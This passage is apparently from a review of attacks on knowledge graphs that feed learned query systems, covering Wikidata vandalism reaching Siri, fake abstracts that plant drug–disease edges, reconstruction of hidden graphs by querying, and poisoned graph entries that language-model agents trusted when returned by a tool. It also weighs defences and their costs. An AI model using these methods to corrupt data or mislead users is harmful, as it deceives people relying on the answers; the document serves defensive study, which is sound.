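Anyone can edit Wikidata, a public knowledge graph that search engines and voice assistants draw on. In 2017, a vandal changed its entry for Bulgaria to list the pop song "Despacito" as the national anthem (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2025, *Graph-Linguistic Fusion*). Apple's assistant Siri then gave users that answer, which was reported corrected by Thursday of the same week (Segarra, 2017, *Siri Thought ‘Despacito’ Was the National Anthem of Bulgaria*). In July 2018, Siri told users that the comics writer Stan Lee had died, though he was alive. Gizmodo's *Siri Erroneously Told People Stan Lee Was Dead* traced the mistake to a user's change to Lee's Wikidata entry.

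Both were one-hop (1p) questions, and a single edit was enough to corrupt each answer. Siri probably looked the facts up, since the Bulgarian answer was correct again within days.

Wikidata receives about 10 edits a second, too many for its volunteer patrollers to check one by one. The sampling method explains why other users had reverted 7.9% of edits in the main part of the sample that Trokhymovych and colleagues collected. The researchers kept every reverted edit and five others for each, then discarded 58% of the reverted ones as self-corrections or parts of edit wars. This would produce a share of about 8% (0.42/5.42) however rare vandalism was. Wikidata's true revert rate is lower, and it doesn't count false edits that nobody noticed.

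The sample is more useful for comparing kinds of edit. Users reverted 11% of insertions, 29% of changes and 35% of removals. ROAR only inserts, so it makes the kind of edit that users reverted least often. But insertions may be made in good faith more often, because anonymous users make fewer of them.

A false edge affects a learned system's answers only if it is still in the graph when the operator copies the graph for training. If a patroller removes it after that, the removal has no effect until the next training run. An attacker who knows the copying schedule could add edges just before the copy. But a hundred false statements around one entry would be easier to notice than a joke about an anthem, and nobody has tested how many would last.

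### Graphs built from documents

Programs build many threat-intelligence and biomedical graphs by reading text, so an attacker can corrupt a graph by publishing a false document instead of editing the graph directly. In *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models* (2021), Ranade, Piplai and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write fake threat reports. Professional threat hunters accepted most of the reports as true, and the reports also added false facts to a cybersecurity knowledge graph. The researchers did not publish the fake reports.

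Real attackers have produced similar material. The slides for *Dynamic Pipeline for Cybersecurity Information Extraction and Understanding* cite a state-backed group that had faked the accounts and blog posts of security researchers. Google discovered the group in January 2021. A graph built from security blogs could have taken in such posts, but no public evidence shows that one did.

Part of ROAR's threat-hunting graph would be harder to alter this way, because it comes from the ATT&CK catalogue and the National Vulnerability Database, whose staff control what is added. Xi and colleagues argue that security systems must also draw on open sources to keep up with new vulnerabilities. In medicine, they expect false facts to enter the graph through third-party datasets.

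Biomedical literature is so large that researchers need language-processing software to turn it into a graph (Dasgupta, Jayagopal and colleagues, 2021, *Adverse Drug Event Prediction Using Noisy Literature-Derived Knowledge Graphs*). For *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024) built such a graph from 3.8 million paper abstracts and tested each stage of an attack on it.

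The first test added one false edge directly between a drug and a disease. The share of promoted drugs that ranked first for the disease rose from 0.3% to 48.2%, and the share in the top ten rose from 1.9% to 64.3%. The graph has 16,468 drugs, so one edge can greatly change how a single link ranks. About a third of the drugs still ranked outside the top ten even though the models had trained on the false edge, as we would expect if true edges dilute a false one. ROAR has no single-edge test to compare with these results.

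Next, Yang and colleagues tested whether a false abstract produces a false edge. They took 2,000 unconnected drug–disease pairs and swapped their names into real abstracts. Each of four extraction programs found the false relation for at least 30% of the pairs. At that rate, an attacker would need about 330 abstracts to plant ROAR's hundred edges, if each abstract contained one.

Their full attack, Scorpius, does better because it starts from a sentence pattern that the extraction program already recognises. ChatGPT expands the sentence into an abstract, and a biomedical language model rewrites it. Adding one such abstract to the 3.8 million moved 71.3% of drug–disease pairs from the top 1,000 to the top ten. Yang and colleagues added the abstract to their own collection, so no journal or preprint server had to accept it.

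One abstract is enough partly because of how the software builds the graph. When papers disagree about how two entities are related, the software takes a majority vote. A single false abstract about a well-studied pair would be outvoted, but Scorpius chooses pairs with no edge, so its abstract is the only vote. Rare and new drugs were easier to promote than common ones, and a graph built from preprints was easier to corrupt than one of the same size built from peer-reviewed papers.

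These tests ranked answers to single-link queries. Nobody has put a set of ROAR edges through document extraction, which would miss some of them and would probably add others from the surrounding text that the attacker did not choose.

### Writing to the database directly

An insider may be able to edit the graph directly, without forging documents. In the code graph that Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues attacked, AI agents connected through a shared database session without per-user permissions, so anyone who could log in could also write to the graph. An outsider would have to trick a user into running a prepared query or tamper with the software that loads the graph. Changes to this graph required no review, whereas changes to source code usually require a colleague's review and leave a record of the author.

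How much the agents trusted the graph depended on how well the attacker imitated it. The table shows how often three language models accepted the invented input sanitiser when they queried the graph through a tool.

| How the attacker presented the false function | Share of trials in which the model trusted it |
|---|---|
| A suspicious name, such as one containing "hack" | 0% |
| A reasonable name with a clue such as the wrong file extension | 15% to 32% |
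| Correct naming and a reference to a known security standard | 100% |

Another scenario presented a false software package as the latest version, and nine models accepted it in all 270 trials. When the graph contained a recommendation for plainly insecure code, three of the models accepted it in at most 20% of trials. They seem to have evaluated the code based on their existing knowledge of programming rather than its source. They would have much less relevant knowledge to draw on for an analyst's question about an obscure piece of malware.

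The result also depended on how the data reached the model. GPT-5.1 never accepted the false sanitiser when the researchers pasted the data into its prompt, but always did when a tool returned the same data. All nine models predate the current generation, so the exact rates may differ for current models.

The experiment shows that an attacker can write to a production graph, which ROAR only assumes. It does not show that false edges would survive training, because the agents sent exact queries. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues also judged from public documentation that Sourcegraph's code assistant meets the same conditions for an attack, but they did not attack it.

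### Getting a copy of the graph

ROAR kept most of its effectiveness when the attacker's surrogate had about half of the graph's facts, or 70% in threat hunting. This is probably the easiest condition to meet for a graph built from public sources. Anyone can download Wikidata, and the sources of ROAR's threat-hunting graph are public.

An attacker can try to reconstruct a private graph from its answers to queries. *All Your Knowledge Belongs to Us* (Xi, 2025) did this with an attack called KGX. The operator hides one category of entity, such as vulnerabilities, by removing its members from every answer. KGX sends queries that start and end at visible entities but pass through the hidden category.

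Suppose the toy graph hides the names of all malware. The attacker asks what mitigates the malware that targets BusyBox and gets credential-reset with high confidence, so some hidden entity must connect the two. Asking what mitigates the malware that launches DDoS attacks also returns credential-reset. To find out whether the same malware lies on both paths, the attacker asks the analyst's original 2i1p question. If credential-reset appears again, KGX merges the two unknown entities into one. Without this merging step, KGX reported 94,490 hidden entities in the threat-hunting graph, which had 3,131.

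The table gives the results for facts in the hidden part of each graph. UMLS is a collection of medical terms and relations, and YAGO is a general-knowledge graph.

| Graph | System | Queries | Hidden facts recovered | Recovered facts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat hunting | Query2Box | 500,000 | 90% | 82% |
| UMLS | GQE | 1,000,000 | 69% | 86% |
| YAGO | BetaE | 500,000 | 65% | 89% |
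| Part of Google's graph | Google's public search interface | 1,000,000 | 61% | 85% |

Google allowed 100,000 free queries a day, so a million would take ten days on one account. KGX used half of its queries to fill in the visible part of the graph, starting with half of that part's facts. The attack still worked, though less well, when Xi started from only 100 or 200 known entities.

These recovery rates are close to or above ROAR's thresholds, but the copies differ from ROAR's surrogates in ways that could matter. Between 11% and 18% of the recovered facts were wrong, while ROAR's surrogates had no such errors. KGX also recovers relations and categories but not the names of hidden entities, and an attacker needs a piece of malware's name to plant a fact about it. Xi suggests matching the unnamed entities to published threat reports, and argues that the structure alone is enough to prepare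 false facts, but tested neither idea. KGX also doesn't identify the type of embedding, and ROAR was much less effective when the attacker guessed the type wrong.

Only the Google test used a real public service, while the other three ran on interfaces that Xi simulated. In the Google test, Xi treated medical topics as private, although Google was not hiding them, and assembled the reference graph through the same interface. That interface may not reason over the graph at all. When Xi asked it how to mitigate network vulnerabilities, its top result was the book *Network Security Assessment*, followed by a security company, which looks more like matching words than following relations.

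### Finding a system to attack

Xi and colleagues give LogRhythm, a commercial security platform, as an example of a system an analyst might query about malware. They do not show that it uses embeddings to answer such questions. A platform could just as well run exact queries over a graph, in which case the edges ROAR chooses would usually be the wrong ones for an attacker to add.

Learned prediction has clearer uses in drug research. *Bridging data and discovery* (2026), a survey of knowledge graphs in science, describes TxGNN, a model that predicts treatments for more than 17,000 diseases. Yang and colleagues report that the company MindRank used a biomedical graph to help discover a drug candidate, and that researchers used another graph-based tool in work on a lung disease. But ranking drugs for a named disease is a 1p query, so Scorpius models the threat more closely than ROAR does.

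Other systems pass facts from a graph to a language model. *A collaborative large language model for drug analysis* describes one whose graph draws on Drugs.com, the UK National Health Service and the PubMed database of medical papers. False edges could mislead such a system by changing what the model reads rather than by moving vectors.

None of these examples shows an organisation relying on embeddings to answer multi-step logical queries. Such systems may exist unreported, because companies have little reason to publish how their internal search tools work. Until someone documents one, ROAR's results apply directly only to research systems and products that an organisation might build from them.

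### Incidents

No known public report describes a deliberate attack on learned logical query answering, though a systematic search of incident records might find one. The Siri errors show that false edges reach users of live products, but each error involved a single fact and looks like vandalism, with no sign of a wider plan.

The lack of reported attacks is weaker evidence that none have happened because such attacks are not easy to notice. People noticed the Siri errors because the answers were absurd or alarming and the subjects were famous. In a steering attack, the attacker can choose a believable answer, such as throat lozenges for a sore throat. Even before any attack, the medical system in the ROAR experiments ranked many correct answers below first place, so a doctor who received bad advice from it would have no obvious reason to suspect a false edge.

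## What defences achieve and what they cost

Xi and colleagues tried two countermeasures against ROAR, one for false edges and one for altered queries. Both weakened some attacks but made the system less accurate on ordinary queries. Other possible defences come from research on single facts, link prediction and image classification, so their results provide little direct evidence about complex queries.

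### Removing the facts that fit worst

A false edge may fit badly with the true edges around it, so Xi and colleagues filter out facts that fit poorly. They train the system on the whole graph, score every stored fact with the fit formula from ROAR's edge search, delete the lowest-scoring facts, and train again. A fact scores low if projecting its first entity along the relation gives a result far from the second entity. The table shows how this filtering affected Hits@5 for queries without the trigger in the 2023 experiments.

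| Task | Nothing deleted | 10% deleted | 30% deleted | Facts in the 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 99,600 |
| Diagnosis | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 564,600 |
| Freebase | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 62,000 |

On vulnerability queries, increasing filtering from 10% to 30% lowered the attacker's Hits@5 by 0.23 when the attack used only false edges. It also lowered clean Hits@5 by 0.21, so some of the attack's decline may reflect a worse model. Filtering had less effect on the attack that combined false edges with altered queries, because the altered queries made up for the lost edges.

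The filter deletes mostly true facts because false ones are rare. ROAR adds 100 false facts to a threat-hunting graph of 996,000 facts. Even if the worst-fitting 10% included all 100, the operator would delete about 1,000 true facts for each false one.

In the preprint, Xi and colleagues deleted up to 10% of the facts and found only a marginal gain in protection. Accuracy fell slightly in threat hunting but rose slightly on the drug graph, which has about 14 times as many edges per entity. They conclude that filtering out facts in this way may not suit sparse graphs.

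The attacker applies the fit formula to the embedding positions that entities should have after the attack, while the filter applies it to the positions they actually have after training on the altered graph. If the false edges have moved an anchor far enough, they fit its new position well and some true edges no longer do.

This happens in the one-dimensional attack described earlier, where the false edge from BusyBox to Miori moves BusyBox to −0.5. Adding 4 for target-by then gives a projection of 3.5.

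| Edge from BusyBox to | Position | Distance from 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mirai (true) | 3 | 0.5 |
| Miori (false) | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Brickerbot (true) | 5 | 1.5 |

A filter that deletes the worst-scoring of these three edges removes a true one. Retraining on the other two puts BusyBox at −1.25, and the question about PDoS attacks now returns credential-reset. Without the filter, the attacker needed five false edges to get that result. The numbers are made up, but the example shows how a filter can help the attacker. On real graphs, filtering did weaken ROAR.

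An attacker who knows about the filter could try to cause this deliberately by retraining the surrogate with the candidate edges, discarding those the filter would catch, and searching for replacements. They could also choose false edges that all pull the anchor to the same place, or an anchor with few true edges to counteract them. The filter would still constrain the attacker somewhat, since an edge that already fits well moves the anchor less. Neither ROAR paper tests such an attacker.

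### Training on altered queries

The other countermeasure trains the model on queries that contain misleading evidence. For each training query, Xi and colleagues use ROAR to generate a version with extra conditions, then add it to the training set with the original correct answer. In the Brickerbot example, the model would learn that firmware-restore is still the right remedy when the query also includes RCE attacks.

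In 2023, training on queries with extra conditions made the combined attack less successful at steering answers, especially when those queries had more extra conditions than the attacker's. It helped much less against disruption. Xi and colleagues explain that a disruption attack can succeed in more ways, because any wrong answer will do.

In the preprint, Xi and colleagues generated the defence's training queries with disruption attacks, and the defence worked best against disruption. The 2023 paper doesn't state the aim of the attacks behind its training queries. If they were steering attacks, both versions of the defence worked best against the kind of attack used in training.

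This defence can't stop an attacker who only adds false edges, because the user's query stays the same, and an unaltered query paired with its usual answer adds nothing to the training set. The answers used for training may also be wrong. If the graph contains the false edge DDoS —launch-by→ Brickerbot, firmware-restore counts as a correct answer to the analyst's original question, and training on altered queries teaches the model to keep giving it.

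Rephrasing questions does little to defend against false relations. In *GraphRAG under Fire*, using five paraphrases of each question lowered the attack's success rate by at most 2.9 percentage points, because every wording still led to the false relation.

In the preprint, training on altered queries lowered clean NDCG@5 by more than 0.19 in threat hunting and Hits@1 by more than 0.11 in the drug study. This is probably because extra conditions are usually informative, so a model that has learned to discount them gets less information from a true one that an analyst adds.

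Xi and colleagues also combined this training with a filter that deleted 1% of facts. Clean accuracy then fell by only 0.02 in threat hunting and rose by 0.04 in the drug study. They don't explain why adding a filter would reverse most of the accuracy loss from the training. Part of the difference could come from the metric, which they don't name in the results table.

The same table doesn't make clear how much the defence weakens the attacks. For the attack that steers vulnerability queries using only false edges, it gives 0.05, while the MRR gain without any defence is 0.53. The 0.05 could be the reduction in that gain, which would mean the defence barely affected the attack, or the gain that remained, which would mean the defence nearly stopped it. The first reading fits better with the marginal effect of deleting ten times as many facts.

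### Detecting false facts

A better detector might find false edges without deleting so many true ones. Operators already need such tools to find ordinary mistakes. *A Survey of Task-Oriented Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2025) reports that about 26% of the facts in NELL, an automatically built graph, are wrong.

Some detectors flag facts that break patterns found elsewhere in the graph, while others learn to recognise trustworthy facts. *Enhancing Large Language Models with Reliable Knowledge Graphs* (2025) describes CAGED, which compares different views of each fact and gives suspicious facts less influence on what it learns about the rest. *Harnessing Diverse Perspectives* (2025) uses several agents to judge a fact from the edges into and out of its two entities.

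ROAR's edges would be hard for these methods to detect. ROAR's plausibility rule already excludes edges between the wrong categories of entity. The false edges also cluster around the trigger's anchors, so they are part of the neighbourhood that a detector would use to judge them.

*SERAG* (2026) tests error detection on deliberately plausible errors. A language model generated false facts for ICEWS18, a graph of political events, using only the graph's own vocabulary. Each detector ranks facts from most to least suspicious, and its score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly its average precision going down the list. With 10% of the facts false, a random order would score about 0.10. SERAG scored 0.321 and 0.258 in two test settings, and the best competing method scored 0.159 and 0.146.

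Suppose a detector catches half of the false facts in a graph and wrongly flags 1% of the true ones. If 10% of the facts are false, about 85% of its alarms are correct. In ROAR's threat-hunting graph, 100 false facts among 996,000 would be about a thousand times rarer, and the same detector would flag 50 false facts and nearly 10,000 true ones. An operator could reduce the number of false alarms by checking only new facts. If the 100 false facts arrived in a batch of 5,000, the detector would flag 50 false facts and 49 true ones.

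These detectors judge one fact at a time. *Logic Diffusion for Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2023) instead measured answers to complex queries. It mixed facts from NELL995 into FB15k and trained Query2Box to identify and block the noisy data. The reported recovery in MRR was 4.1% with 10% noise, 12.9% with 30% and 7.3% with 50%. Facts from another graph are probably easier to recognise than edges chosen to fit, so we can infer little about ROAR from these results.

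*Don't Worry About Quality* (2026) tests multi-hop retrieval with injected errors that more closely resemble ROAR's edges. One of these errors replaces an entity with another of the same type, as in DDoS —launch-by→ Brickerbot. The replacement is random, whereas an attacker would pick one that makes a particular wrong answer more likely.

### Checking where facts come from

An operator can also record the source of each fact and give less weight to facts from unreliable sources. Xi and colleagues cite work by Mitra, Piplai and colleagues (2021) on using such records to counter fake threat reports in cybersecurity graphs.

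Source weights would be easiest to add to systems that read stored edges. CQD-Hybrid scores every stored edge as 1, so in the earlier example a single false edge gave firmware-restore a score of 1 and put it above credential-reset, which scored 0.8. If the false edge came from an unknown blog and was scored 0.3, firmware-restore would also score 0.3 and rank below credential-reset, the right answer.

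A true warning that appears first on an unknown blog would get the same low weight. This is a serious drawback in threat hunting, where analysts need information about new attacks quickly. Scores also fall further for longer queries, because the weights multiply. If every true edge scores 0.8, a one-hop answer scores 0.8 and a three-hop answer scores 0.512, so a cut-off that works for single links could reject good answers to multi-hop questions.

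The attacker can respond to source weighting by publishing the same claim in several places, so the operator needs to count copies of one report as a single source. Source weights also fail if someone alters a document that the operator trusts. In *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025), changing less than 0.05% of the text used to build a graph cut question-answering accuracy from 95% to 50%, and the edits evaded existing defences.

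Checking facts against outside evidence avoids relying on the original source, but the evidence may be missing. *Less but Sufficient* (2026) tested this on facts selected for WebQSP and CWQ questions, many of which need several hops. The check produced a result for only 451 of 17,881 fact mentions (2.5%), but for about 95% of facts in denser sets of up to 20 around a suspected error. It flagged every error for which it produced a result, but also 99.4% of the true facts. These errors occurred naturally, and there is no reason to expect the check to do better on errors designed to look plausible.

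Checking retrieved facts against the language model's own knowledge has had limited success so far. In *GraphRAG under Fire*, it lowered the attack success rate by 0.9 to 5.8 percentage points. In *RAG Safety*, systems retrieved at least one false fact for over 90% of attacked questions. The language model sometimes ignored the false facts, but models that reasoned better over graphs were also easier to mislead.

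### Requiring independent support

One defence for multi-hop queries is to accept an answer only if two reasoning trees that share no edges support it. A wrong answer has no complete tree before the attack, so the attacker must add at least one false edge to each. This raises the minimum number of false edges from one to two.

On the toy graph, the analyst's question about malware that targets BusyBox and launches DDoS attacks shows both the benefit and the cost. To make firmware-restore an answer, the attacker now needs both of these edges:

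- Mirai —mitigate-by→ firmware-restore, which completes a tree through Mirai
- DDoS —launch-by→ Brickerbot, which completes a tree through Brickerbot

The right answer, credential-reset, has only one tree, through Mirai. The rule rejects it even without an attack, so after the attacker adds both edges, the system returns only the wrong answer. The rule would reject every right answer to the seven example questions in the introduction, because each has just one tree.

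Counting paths without checking for shared edges would not work, because several paths can depend on the same false edge. For example, in the 3p question "which malware shares a mitigation with whatever launches PDoS?", the false edge PDoS —launch-by→ Miori makes Miori an answer by two paths, one through credential-reset and one through software-update.

The rule would reject fewer correct answers on well-connected graphs. In Xi and colleagues' medical graph, where most treatments are linked to many diagnoses, many correct treatments could have a second tree. In their threat-hunting graph, where the average mitigation is linked to less than one vulnerability, the rule would reject many correct mitigations. A milder version could rank answers by their number of independent trees instead of rejecting any, but one false edge could still add a wrong answer lower in the list.

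An answer to a one-hop (1p) query has only one edge in its tree, so that edge needs another form of support. HEAR, one of the detectors in the survey, checks a fact against the other paths between its two entities. But attackers can forge such paths too. *Resilience in Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2024) describes an attack on link prediction that inserts whole paths to make a false fact look likely.

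Requiring k independent trees forces the attacker to add at least k false edges. ROAR's budget of 100 would easily cover two or three, though the added edges would have to complete the trees, which its search isn't designed to do. With an embedding model, the operator would also have to search the stored graph for the trees after the model ranked its answers. This check would reject answers that depend on missing links, and finding those answers is the main reason to use an embedding model.

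### Guarantees from separate parts of the data

None of the defences so far guarantees that an answer will survive an attack. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain such a guarantee by splitting the training data into separate parts, training one model on each and taking a majority vote. A false example enters only one part, so it can change only one vote. If the leading answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, then, ignoring ties, the result can't change as long as

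number of added or removed examples ≤ (n₁ − n₂)/2

If 40 of 50 models vote for one answer and 6 vote for the runner-up, 17 changes cannot alter the result. Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of the test predictions against more than 500 inserted images on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs that are harder to classify.

Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*, apply this to graphs by assigning each edge to one of 50 or 60 parts. They report guarantees against up to 25 or 30 changed edges, the most the formula allows when every model agrees. Many predictions have a much smaller margin. On a set of protein graphs, the share of predictions that were both correct and guaranteed fell from 0.744 with no changed edges to 0.518 with five, 0.260 with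 ten and zero with 15.

Ordinary accuracy usually fell by about 5 points or less, although on one dataset it dropped from 0.99 to 0.88. The operator also has to train 50 or 60 models. *AGNNCert* (2025) uses the same kind of split when a trained model reads the graph, which would suit systems such as UltraQuery better. Both methods classify nodes or whole graphs rather than rank answers to queries.

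Splitting a knowledge graph would be much more damaging, because many of its facts appear only once. A guarantee against ROAR's 100 edges needs at least 200 parts and a nearly unanimous vote. The average entity in the threat-hunting graph has about 11 edges, counting both directions, so it would have no edges in at least 189 of those parts. Most models would be trained without any facts about it, so their votes would be guesses.

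Splitting the graph harms longer queries more. With 50 parts, one model always has the stored edge that answers a 1p query, but the three edges behind a 2i1p answer all fall into the same part only once in 2,500 cases. Any model without all three would have to predict at least one of them from a graph with 98% of its facts missing.

An operator could instead give all the edges that start from an entity to the same model. A hundred false edges from Google Chrome would then affect only one vote, ignoring inverse edges. But no other model would have any true facts that start from Google Chrome, so the vote would be useless for questions about it.

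A better way of splitting may not help much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that splitting methods already come within a constant factor of the best possible protection, provided the models learn from as few examples as possible. If this is right, no method that learns only from the graph can strongly protect answers that depend on a single stored fact.

The guarantee also doesn't cover altered queries. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that it covers attacks with a trigger only if altering the input would fail without false training data. In the 2023 ROAR experiments, attacks that altered queries succeeded without any false edges.

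*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a paper on language models that draw on outside knowledge, reports that a certified defence for knowledge graphs cut an attack's success rate from 92.3% to 8.7% in 1,000 trials. These measured rates don't set an upper limit on the success of other attacks.

Song, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Denoising*, take a different approach and guarantee predictions against small movements of the vectors. They add random noise of scale σ to the embeddings many times and measure how often the right entity still comes first. If that share is reliably at least p, and p is above one half, the prediction is safe against any movement shorter than

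σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For p = 0.9 this is about 1.28σ.

Training on noisy vectors roughly doubled the MRR of the link predictor TuckER under heavy noise, from 0.141 to 0.286, but the share of test links with a guarantee stayed at 0.253. To use this guarantee against ROAR, an operator would also need to know how far 100 false edges can move an anchor's vector during training, and the method does not bound that distance. Song and colleagues tested only single links, though they point out that errors in the vectors grow as a query takes more hops.
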